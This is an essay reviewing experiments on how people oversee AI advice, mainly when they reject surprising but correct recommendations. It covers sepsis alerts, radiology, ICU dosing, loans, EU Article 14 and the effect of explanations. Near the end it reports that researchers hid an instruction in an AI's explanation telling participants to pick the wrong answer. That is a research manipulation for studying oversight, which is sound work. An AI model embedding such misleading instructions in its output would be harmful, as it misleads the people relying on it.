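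Before each round, these players said whether they intended to follow the tip. The people who later called it counterintuitive were significantly less likely to intend to follow it in the second, third and fourth rounds without the chef, with correlations of about −0.3. In the first of those rounds the correlation was only −0.14, which could easily be chance. The strongest correlation, −0.46, was between bad outcomes and intentions in the third round. This might mean that poor results discouraged people more than the initial surprise did. But 60 people are too few to separate the two effects, and players gave their reasons after the game, when someone who had done badly with the tip might well have remembered it as seeming odd from the start.

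Some people wanted to follow the tip but didn't manage to, so the 24% who followed it at the start don't include everyone who accepted it. People's intentions were significantly correlated with their actions only in the last two rounds, and even then the correlations were about 0.3.

This also limits what an organisation can gain by pushing people to accept good advice. In a later experiment with 1,496 players, the team paid some of them to follow the tip for two rounds. In the final round, after the payments had stopped, these players' compliance was 18% higher than that of players who had only seen the tip, but they finished only 0.4 steps faster on average. Introducing the change gradually did not meaningfully increase compliance by the end of the game.

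### Surprising suggestions after good or bad news

If people start to accept odd advice when their own method is failing, their response to it should depend on how well they think they are doing. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) tested this by controlling what people believed about their own performance.

Their first study had 193 participants, who each solved four number puzzles online. The first two were simple series that rose steadily, and everyone learned they had solved them. After the third, the researchers told about half the participants that they were right and the rest that they were wrong, regardless of their answers. The fourth puzzle was the series 4, 12, blank, 28, blank. An easy solution is 20 and 36, adding 8 each time. But 93 participants also saw the numbers 40 and 36 suggested by what they believed was an AI with a 70% accuracy record. Those numbers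 make the series rise sharply and then fall, unlike anything in the earlier puzzles.

About a third of the 93 people dismissed the suggestion without considering it. Another 38% tried to make sense of it and gave up. The other 29% accepted it, but almost none of them could explain it.

The faked feedback made a large difference. The researchers report it as odds ratios, where the odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

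- People who had just heard that they were right had 5.53 times the odds of dismissing the suggestion out of hand, compared with people who had just heard that they were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.15 to 14.23).
- People who had just heard that they were wrong had 3.04 times the odds of accepting it (1.13 to 8.14).
- Being told they were wrong also multiplied the odds of accepting it without understanding it, as opposed to dismissing it out of hand, by 7.33 (2.20 to 24.50).

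The intervals are wide, so the direction of these effects is much better established than their size.

This response is partly reasonable, because someone who has just got a puzzle wrong has less reason to trust their method on the next one. But accepting an answer they couldn't explain was usually a poor choice, because the researchers had said they would halve the bonus for correct answers without an explanation. If the AI was right 70% of the time, copying it blindly earned 35% of the full bonus on average. Copying was therefore better only for people who thought their own explained answer had less than a 35% chance of being right.

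A second study, in which 50 master's students thought aloud as they worked, suggests that people often came to accept the AI's answer by trying to justify it. Students who had just heard they were wrong spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the answer, compared with 41 seconds for those who had heard they were right. Of the 11 students who accepted the answer, seven had spent all their remaining time trying to justify it and never looked for a solution of their own. Of the 12 who dismissed it with little or no thought, 11 had just heard they were right.

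In the third study, all 163 participants were told they had got the third puzzle wrong. They then saw either no suggestion or one of three AI suggestions: a familiar kind of pattern (16 and 44), the odd suggestion from the first study (40 and 36), or an absurd one that fitted no pattern (48 and 36).

| AI suggestion | Gave a valid answer |
|---|---|
| None | 89.7% |
| Familiar | 90% |
| Odd but defensible | 100% |
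| Absurd | 65% |

Only the absurd suggestion had a statistically significant effect compared with no suggestion, reducing the odds of a valid answer by a factor of 4.7. Shaken confidence therefore made people more open to an unexpected idea without making them good at judging whether it was sound.

The third study also gives some direct evidence about surprise. The odds of people accepting the unusual suggestion were about a third of the odds of them accepting the familiar one (p = 0.023), even though all the suggestions came from the same supposed AI and everyone had received the same bad news. The comparison across all three suggestions fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), so this result needs repeating.

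The fourth puzzle had several valid answers, including the obvious one, so people could ignore the odd suggestion without losing accuracy. This design therefore does not test how people respond to correct advice. It does show that people can dismiss or blindly accept the same strange suggestion depending on how confident they feel, even when their confidence has nothing to do with the suggestion's quality. An overseer may therefore be most likely to dismiss a surprising choice unexamined after a run of good results, and most likely to approve one unexamined just after making a mistake.

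### Advice to charge less

Advice can also be unwelcome because of what it asks people to give up. Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, studied this with a simulated holiday rental. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played hosts who knew that similar properties had rented for $110 to $170. They set a price, received a recommendation from either a human or an AI adviser, and then chose their final price. The adviser told some hosts to raise their price and others to lower it, and following the advice would always have increased their expected revenue.

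Charging less can earn more, odd as that may seem, because an empty property earns nothing. Suppose a host has a 60% chance of renting at $150 and an 80% chance at $130. The higher price brings in $90 on average and the lower one $104.

Students were significantly less likely to accept advice to cut their price than advice to raise it. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. A price cut is a definite loss, and it is easy to undervalue the better chance of finding a guest that comes with it.

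The students followed AI advisers somewhat more than human ones, even when the advice was to charge less. The researchers suggest that people think AI is better at tasks involving data. Only about half the students asked for an explanation, and those who did often kept their original price anyway.

All the advice in this experiment disagreed with the student's own price, so the experiment doesn't compare surprising advice with unsurprising advice. It does show that people accept some disagreements much more easily than others. People are likely to resist a correct choice more when it involves a visible sacrifice, such as AlphaGo giving up a group of stones, than when it is merely unusual.

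### How far the advice is from one's own estimate

When advice is a number, its distance from a person's own estimate is a simple measure of how surprising it is. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv reported in 2004 that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their first estimate. The advice in his experiments came from other people, so this effect is not limited to advice from machines. He also found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that using advice improved accuracy, though less than it could have.

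Is it a mistake to discount distant advice? It is if the person knows how accurate both sides usually are. Suppose the estate agent from the earlier example and her pricing program both make unbiased estimates with independent errors. The weight that gives the most accurate final estimate is then:

ideal weight of advice = her error variance ÷ (her error variance + the program's error variance)

The error variance is the average squared error. If her estimate and the program's are equally accurate, she should move halfway towards the program's figure, whether it is $10,000 or $100,000 away, because the formula doesn't include distance.

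But the distance between the two estimates matters if the program sometimes fails completely. Say that her errors and the program's both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $30,000, but that one time in ten the program mixes up its records and produces a random price between zero and $1 million. A figure close to hers probably comes from a working program, but one very far from hers probably comes from a mix-up.

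| Gap between the estimates | Chance that the program is working | Ideal weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 99% | 0.49 |
| $100,000 | 84% | 0.42 |
| $150,000 | 14% | 0.07 |

In this case, she should take moderately surprising advice almost as seriously as unsurprising advice, and practically ignore advice that is extremely surprising.

This assumes that only the program can fail badly. A huge gap is evidence of a serious mistake, but either the agent or the program could have made it. Suppose the agent misreads the property's details one time in ten, the program fails only one time in a hundred, and either failure produces a random price. Then a gap too large for ordinary error is 11 times as likely to be caused by her mistake as by the program's. In that case, she should give the program's advice more weight when it is very far from her own estimate.

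Discounting surprising advice is therefore sensible for people who make large errors less often than their adviser, and harmful for those who make them more often. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the overseer disagreed with the system 30 times and was wrong in 25 of those cases, so that overseer should not treat disagreement as a sign of a faulty system. But people who judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them will count their own mistakes against it, and so will have trouble discovering whether they or the adviser makes large errors more often.

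The kitchen players were unusually well placed to find out whether the tip worked. They knew that the best strategy had changed, they had never managed the new kitchen, and trying the tip could cost them at most a small bonus. Even so, about three-quarters of them didn't follow the tip in the first round.

### Is it the surprise or the machine?

In these experiments, people resisted the advice mainly because of its content, and there is no sign that they did so because they disliked machines. The best evidence is the kitchen experiment, where no player knew that the algorithm's tip came from an algorithm. In every round, the share of players who followed that tip was at least 35 percentage points lower than the share who followed the earlier players' tip.

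Bastani and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which some players saw "Server should cook twice" labelled as a tip from an AI algorithm, while others saw it without a source. Slightly more people followed the tip with the AI label, but the difference was not significant. Only 90 people completed the pilot, about 45 per group, so it could have missed a difference of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction. The AI label could therefore have made people modestly less likely to follow the tip, but not by enough to explain the main result.

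The rental experiment also suggests this, since students were more willing to follow an AI than a person. Logg's experiments found a similar pattern, with people giving more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

Surprise doesn't explain the whole 35-point gap, though. Some players wanted to follow the tip and couldn't, and others gave it up after it made their results worse. The gap also partly reflects how many people would have had the server cook once anyway. No experiment here gave large groups the same correct advice from a human and from an AI, in both a surprising and an unsurprising form, so we can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of the advice's source.

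The two could also reinforce each other over time. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing its errors, and an overseer who never learns the right answer will count a surprising but correct choice as an error. Correct choices could therefore reduce people's confidence in a system. The kitchen players saw their score after every round, which partly protected them from this and is probably one reason more of them followed the tip as the game went on.

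## Do professionals overrule correct AI advice at work?

Professionals often overrule AI advice, but researchers can seldom show that the advice was correct. A radiologist, for example, may never learn whether the AI was right about a patient, while the kitchen game had a known best answer. The clearest figures come from a simulated intensive-care ward, where doctors blocked 83% of dangerous AI recommendations but also 29% of acceptable ones. Overrides can also improve decisions, as they did in a field experiment on loans when staff overrode the algorithm mainly in cases where its reasons seemed to contradict each other.

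### Radiologists who disagreed with the AI

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) draws on ten months of observing 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. The lung, breast and children's departments each had an AI tool that gave results without explaining them. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. In all three departments, the AI disagreed with the radiologist's first opinion in most of the cases the researchers observed.

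The lung specialists regularly changed their diagnoses in response to the tool. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan and compared it with older scans. One doctor accepted two of three unexpected marks and rejected the third.

Lebovitz and colleagues found that radiologists in two departments either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much reflection. The breast specialists usually glanced at a mark from the AI and dismissed it, which one of them called "blowing it off". Each saw over 100 patients a day, spending less than three minutes on each, and years of experience had convinced them that the marks were rarely useful. In the children's department, radiologists estimated the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand, and the AI roughly agreed with them only about a third of the time.

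The difference is more likely to come from the lung specialists' ability to check a surprising result than from the tools' accuracy. Published research had found the lung and breast tools about as good as radiologists at detecting cancer. The lung specialists' scans showed the same spot from many angles, so they could often settle a disagreement with the tool in a few minutes. They thought this was worth doing because the tool had sometimes found real nodules that they had missed.

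Lebovitz and colleagues give no override rate. They could not tell whether the breast specialists' dismissals of the AI harmed anyone, because the hospital lacked full information on what later happened to patients. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about a spot that the AI had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it benign. Following the AI might have spared the patient a second visit. But missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so a radiologist can reasonably order the test even when the AI is probably right that nothing is wrong.

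Radiologists can also rely on AI too much. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and this affected experienced radiologists too. At the hospital Lebovitz and colleagues studied, radiologists had to reach their own view before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice.

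### Sepsis alerts for patients who still look well

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. An earlier warning could be more useful, but it is also more likely to surprise the clinician because the patient may still look well.

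Ginestra and colleagues (2019), in *Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock*, asked clinicians about the alerts they had received from one such system. Among providers (doctors and others who direct treatment), 62% said the alert had not changed their view of the patient's risk, and only 9% said it had changed what they did. Some clinicians may already have suspected sepsis, so these figures are not override rates. Elaine Chen, a physician who commented on the study, was wary of a system that flagged stable patients 80% of the time, but she hesitated to dismiss it just because clinicians were unenthusiastic.

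Records from five Johns Hopkins hospitals give a better measure. Their system, called TREWS, lets clinicians record whether they think a patient has sepsis when an alert appears. Over two years they did so in 28,243 cases. The table compares their answers with a later classification based on the patients' records. (The counts are approximate because they come partly from rounded percentages.)

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert |
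|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 5,400 | 2,200 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | 5,300 | 15,400 |

Clinicians dismissed 62% of these alerts, and about seven in eight of the dismissals were right. They dismissed three-quarters of the false alarms, but also 29% of the alerts about patients who did have sepsis. Some of these last dismissals may also have been right at the time, because the question was whether the patient had sepsis at that moment, not whether they would develop it.

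Surprise probably played a part in the mistaken dismissals. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert about a real case when the patient was younger or lacked key symptoms of sepsis. They were also more likely to dismiss one in the evening or at night, which suggests that workload or staffing mattered. When clinicians confirmed a real case within three hours of the alert, the typical patient's first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when they dismissed the alert or left it unanswered. This estimate adjusts for some differences between the patients, but part of the gap may exist because obvious cases are easier both to confirm and to treat quickly.

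The developers of TREWS had already made its alerts less surprising. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians who used the system. In response to early feedback from staff, the developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, because clinicians might reject a warning they couldn't verify at the bedside. This probably helped TREWS win acceptance. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, whereas Henry and colleagues say that users of most such systems respond to between 6% and 45%. But waiting also gives up some of the advantage of detecting sepsis before a doctor can.

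The interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on a sepsis alert before symptoms appeared. Some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said they would need to see a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

Ignoring a surprising alert is sensible when the system is poor at giving early warnings. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 article, reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of cases in practice, and that it identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall but only 53% of the time when it had to rely on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model did well mostly when clinicians already suspected an infection, so its surprising alerts were its least reliable. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, partly because of heavy workloads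 and partly because of the number of false alarms.

### Safe and unsafe advice in intensive care

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a simulated ward to test how 38 intensive-care doctors would react to the same patient with different advice, which hospital records can't show. Each doctor saw six sepsis cases, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change the prescription. The doctor also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended treatment automatically.

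The researchers had made up all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because they involved an extreme overdose or underdose. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers also report that doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe ones, but this includes doctors who let the treatment go ahead while asking for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29% leaves out such requests, so the two figures aren't comparable. Doctors wanted a second opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations too.

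The doctors could clearly tell the two kinds of advice apart. They changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 cases after seeing the AI's advice, so they did not simply ignore it. When the nurse tried up to three times to change their minds about an unsafe recommendation, only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and let the treatment go ahead.

However, the experiment did not test surprising but correct advice. The researchers designed the unsafe recommendations so that most clinicians would find them inappropriate, and an independent panel of specialists checked them. A doctor could therefore do well by rejecting any dose that looked extreme. A doctor with that habit would also reject a better treatment that no doctor had thought of. Festor and colleagues call this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma", because doctors may get no explanation that would help them tell such a treatment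 from a harmful one.

Eye-tracking gives some evidence that the doctors judged the advice by how it looked. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The doctors did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice, whereas the lung specialists had gone back to the scan when the AI surprised them.

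It is harder to say how many of the stopped safe recommendations were mistakes. Nobody knows the ideal doses for a given patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely. Someone with a different plan might reasonably prefer it. But if stopping safe advice has any cost, that cost matters more as the AI improves. Suppose doctors always stop 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones:

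| Share of recommendations that are unsafe | Stops per 100 recommendations | Share of stops that block unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (as in the experiment) | 47 | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 34 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 | 3% |

If the system were very reliable, nearly all the treatments doctors stopped would be acceptable ones. In practice, doctors would probably intervene less as they came to trust it, but they might then also miss more of the rare dangerous recommendations.

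### Loans and credit ratings

Tian Lu of Arizona State University ran a field experiment with staff who evaluated loan applications with the help of an algorithm. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, he says that the algorithm was highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. People improved on it by correcting a few mistakes, but disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse.

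Lu varied whether the staff could see the main factors behind each recommendation. Those who could see them did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree. They did best when they overrode it because its reasons seemed inconsistent, for example if it rejected an applicant while listing mostly favourable factors. As a result, they wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more who went on to default. The ASU account gives no override rate, so it doesn't show how rare useful overrides were.

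*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies in which participants estimated credit ratings, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. When the two estimates were far apart, participants were more likely to revise theirs, but their final figure still stayed closer to their first estimate than to the AI's. Those who moved further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors.

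Participants made 30 of these decisions over three sessions and learned how accurate they and the AI had been. Their initial estimates gradually moved closer to the AI's and they came to rely on it more, but most never adopted its estimates outright. Full-time employees behaved much like the other participants. People stuck to their own estimates slightly more when the adviser was human, so dislike of machines again doesn't explain their reluctance to follow the AI.

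Departing from the algorithm helped the loan staff and hurt the people rating credit, but these results don't necessarily conflict. The loan staff did best when they overrode the algorithm in a few cases that showed signs of a mistake. The people rating credit tended to discount its advice whether or not anything seemed wrong. They were also doing an experimental task, and we can't assume that lenders with money at risk would discount the advice as much.

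### Managers who set their own prices

Companies often let managers override a data-driven tool because the managers may have information that the tool lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), a study of a chain of car-parts shops, gives this as the usual reason. For example, a shop manager might know that a nearby competitor is about to close.

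Whether a company benefits from letting staff overrule a system depends on the alternative. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales staff depart from list prices, which seems to have benefited the company. But the researchers estimate that its profits could have been up to 27% higher still if it had used the information behind those list prices to calculate the best price for each market. The staff were correcting a crude pricing system, and would have had much less to correct in a better one.

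The pattern of overrides can also suggest whether managers are using local knowledge. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain gave local managers authority over prices. They did not use it for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Managers responding to local conditions would probably have raised these prices in some places and cut them in others. Their shared tendency to raise them looks more like a habit, although it could also mean that head office had set the prices too low.

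### When does an override carry private information?

An override is most likely to help when the overseer knows a relevant fact that the system did not use. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) records a nurse's account of a sepsis alert at a hospital in Nevada. The alert triggered an urgent protocol that included intravenous fluids, but the patient had a dialysis catheter. The nurse objected that the fluids could dangerously overload the patient, and a physician ordered a different treatment. The alert may still have been right about the sepsis, since the nurse's information was a reason to change the treatment but not to dismiss the warning.

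How strong does such information need to be? In the earlier example of 100 decisions, 25 of the system's 30 surprising choices were correct, so the odds were 5 to 1 in its favour. Suppose the overseer then notices a fact that turns up ten times as often when the system is wrong as when it is right. To update the odds, divide them by ten:

odds that the system is right = 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, or a probability of about 33%

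The overseer should now probably overrule the system. If the fact is only twice as common when the system is wrong than when it is right, the odds fall to 2.5 to 1, and the system still has a 71% chance of being right. A feeling that the choice looks odd shouldn't change the odds further, because the original odds already take it into account.

Doctors often have information that a system lacks, because they can see and talk to the patient. One emergency doctor told Henry and colleagues that TREWS "can't help you with what it can't see". But bedside information can also mislead. A patient looking well is evidence against sepsis, but only weak evidence if the system is meant to detect sepsis before the patient looks ill.

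People may also fail to use good information they have. The EDPS notes that an operator may hesitate to overrule a system for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Others doubt that they are qualified to challenge it. An organisation that discourages all overrides would lose valuable ones, such as the nurse's objection, along with those based only on surprise.

### When the AI is better than the experts

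As AI overtakes experts, it will be right in a larger share of their disagreements. AI already matches or exceeds physicians' performance in radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a Microsoft study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials.

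These two figures set a lower limit on how often the AI was right when only one side was. The AI was wrong in 17% of cases, so the physicians alone could have been right in at most 17%. If they were, the AI's lead of 47 percentage points means that it alone was right in 64%. That is 64 of the 81 cases in every 100 where only one side was right, or 79%. If the physicians alone were right less often, the AI's share would be higher. On the study's more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%, so the same calculation gives at least 73%.

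A physician who overruled the AI in every disagreement would therefore usually replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. But a simulated case gives physicians little information that the AI lacks. They can get such information by seeing a real patient, so the AI's advantage could be smaller in practice.

One response is to stop asking doctors to second-guess the AI case by case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises an editorial in which Eric Topol, a physician, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, argue for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists. Rajpurkar says medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". Separate roles would prevent many mistaken overrides but also remove some chances to catch the AI's errors, so somebody would still have to check its work another way.

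### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and many kinds of medical device. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The requirement was originally due to start applying to uses such as credit scoring in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

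Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI, but it has no matching clause about the tendency to reject correct output. The EDPS briefing is not a legal interpretation, but it sets a more demanding standard, under which oversight is effective only if it has a real, positive impact on outcomes. The doctors in the simulated ward had all the power to intervene that Article 14 requires. Whether their oversight would have met the EDPS standard depends on how much harm they prevented by stopping the unsafe treatments and how much they caused by stopping the safe ones.

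## Do explanations or good results win trust?

Good results win trust more reliably than explanations do, provided people see the results. In an experiment with 1,511 participants, people relied more on an AI when they learned how its forecasts had turned out, while explaining the forecasts made little difference. Explanations can persuade people to accept an answer, but in several experiments they did so almost regardless of whether the answer was right. Explanations seem to help most when they give people something easy to check.

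### Accurate but hard to understand

People may distrust good results that they can't explain. Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found some evidence of this in *Making sense of recommendations*, which compared computer recommender systems with humans at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. The systems did better than both strangers and the person's own friends and family. People were still reluctant to rely on the systems, partly because they found a human's way of choosing jokes easier to understand.

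Jokes are a matter of personal taste, though, and people tend to prefer human judgement when they think a task calls for personal treatment. So the reluctance probably had other causes too. If poor understanding were the main cause, explaining how a system works should make people rely on it much more.

People may also want explanations only at certain times. In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations*, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 227 people use a fictitious dating site that found matches with an algorithm and explained the algorithm in detail, briefly or not at all. According to Penn State, users expected five matches and got two, five or ten, and those who got two or ten also saw a message saying that five was typical. TUN's *When Do We Want AI to Explain Itself?* reports that users' trust and their wish to understand the system both depended on whether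 it had met, exceeded or fallen short of their expectations. Sun told Penn State that people just go along with a system if it works fine.

This suggests that unexplained results don't bother people much until the results are unexpected. But anyone can see at once that getting ten matches instead of five is a pleasant surprise, whereas an overseer who faces a surprising choice doesn't yet know whether the system has done better or worse than expected. The experiment also had nine groups of only about 25 people each, so it could have missed fairly large differences between them.

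### Explanations compared with results

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) compared how explanations and results affect trust. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. For each couple, they saw the two people's ages and races, how the pair had rated each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and how similar their interests were. They gave their prediction as a probability, saw an AI's prediction and could then revise their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

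The researchers randomly assigned people to one of six conditions. Some saw no explanation, some saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the AI in general, and some saw a chart of the factors that had influenced it for that particular couple. About half of each group also got outcome feedback, meaning that after each final answer they learned what the couple had really decided.

The team ran the experiment twice, with 800 people from one recruitment site and 711 from another. The table shows each effect in standard deviations, estimated as the midpoint of the published confidence interval.

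| | Increase in weight of advice (first run, second run) | Reduction in error (first run, second run) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30, 0.27 | 0.16, 0.05 |
| General explanation | 0.15, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.00 |
| Explanation for each couple | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.05, −0.01 |

Only outcome feedback significantly increased reliance on the AI in both runs of the experiment. All four estimates of the effect of explanations were positive, so explanations may have a small effect that the experiment couldn't establish. But people who got no explanation relied on the AI more once they could see its results, which is evidence against the idea that people generally distrust good results they can't explain.

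This seems to contradict Dietvorst's studies, in which seeing a model's results made people less willing to use it. The explanation may be that people respond to how often a system visibly succeeds, which depends on the task as well as the system. A couple either wants a second date or doesn't, so people saw the AI get most cases right, whereas Dietvorst's participants saw a model miss most of its targets.

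Feedback increased reliance much more than it improved accuracy, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to more extreme reactions to the AI's predictions. Suppose someone first estimates 40% and the AI predicts 60%. A final answer of 75% overshoots the prediction, for a weight of advice of 1.75, while a final answer of 30% contradicts it by moving in the opposite direction, for a weight of −0.5. Feedback increased the share of answers that overshot from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that contradicted the AI from 3.2% to 6.6%.

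Contradicting the AI made answers worse on average, but with overshooting, answers kept improving until the weight of advice reached about 2 and then got worse. This is partly because the researchers measured error as the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, which counted as either 0% or 100%. Under that measure, someone who thought a date was likely would do best on average by answering 100%. The harm from overshooting is therefore less clear than the harm from contradiction.

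### After the AI lets someone down

Ahn's team also looked at how each answer affected the next one. With feedback, people who had given the AI's prediction more weight for one couple tended to give it more weight for the next couple too. But when they had moved towards the AI's prediction and then learned that their own first estimate had been closer, they gave the AI's prediction less weight for the next couple, sometimes even moving away from it, and made larger errors. This pattern did not appear among people without feedback, who couldn't know that their first estimate had been closer.

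This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not randomly choose who followed the AI. But the reaction is easy to understand, because someone who follows bad advice has given up a better answer of their own. The reaction is also often a mistake. Suppose the AI correctly gives a couple a 70% chance of wanting a second date. Three in ten such couples still won't want one. A person who raised their estimate from 40% to 70% on the AI's advice and then hears that the couple said no will feel misled, even though the advice was sound.

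Good results therefore increase trust on average, but bad luck can undo some of that gain. The participants were also unusually well placed to learn, because they saw the outcome every time. Overseers often never see the outcome, or see it only for the choices they allowed.

### Do explanations help people tell right from wrong?

More trust is useful only if people place it in correct answers. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw data such as grades and tuition debts, made a prediction, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which facts had most influenced it, shown through highlighting, a bar chart or a written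 text.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their first choice.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without AI experience found the texts very persuasive, but they switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. People with experience were more discerning, though no more so than participants in general. Experience didn't help with the bar charts either, since experienced people who saw them switched to 53% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. These comparisons came from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups, so the exact figures are uncertain.

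An explanation that persuades people whether or not the system is right can still make their decisions more accurate. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the overseer alone gets 70 right and disagrees with the system 30 times, and the system is right in 25 of those disagreements. If the overseer switches to the system's answer at the same rates as the people without AI experience who saw texts, they get about 86 right, compared with about 81 at the experienced people's rates. The less discerning overseer does better because the system is right in most of the disagreements.

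Now suppose the system is right in only 5 of the 30 disagreements. The less discerning overseer gets about 56 answers right and the more discerning one about 63, both fewer than the 70 they would have got right by ignoring the system.

So if accuracy rises when a company adds explanations to a good AI system, the explanations may only have made people accept more of its answers, and the rise doesn't show that oversight has improved. In the first case, people would have got 90 answers right by accepting everything, without any explanations.

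*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on AI recommendations. In this field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals submitted to a health equity competition. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 (an OpenAI language model) to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw the model's written reasons. The researchers call the increased reliance an oversight paradox because explanations are supposed to strengthen human judgement.

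The effect on the quality of decisions is less certain. One version of the paper reports that evaluators who received AI recommendations, with or without written explanations, did better than those working alone. A later version, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, concludes that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Both versions still agree that people followed the recommendations more when they were explained. Quality is hard to measure here because nobody knows for certain which early-stage ideas deserve to pass.

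Explanations might have this effect partly because they make the AI seem responsible for the decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be wrong half the time. On average, over 12 cars, participants followed the AI's advice from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. People who found the AI's reasoning clearer also thought it more competent and more responsible for the result. Those who held either belief more strongly tended to follow more wrong advice, but neither belief was clearly linked to following right advice.

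These links are correlations between people's opinions and their behaviour, so they are weak evidence of cause. The group that saw explanations followed wrong advice only slightly more often than the group that saw none, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When surprise is a useful warning

People pay more attention to an AI when it surprises them. Spillner's participants spent about twice as long on their final choice when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the AI's explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown this explanation, 87% didn't follow the instruction, probably because they hadn't read that far. The AI had agreed with all of them, so they had little reason to read its explanation.

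In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) examined whether this kind of surprise helps people catch errors. They asked 218 people to rate six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score of their suitability. The score was accurate for three applicants, judging by six graduate students' ratings in a pilot study, and 40% too low for the other three.

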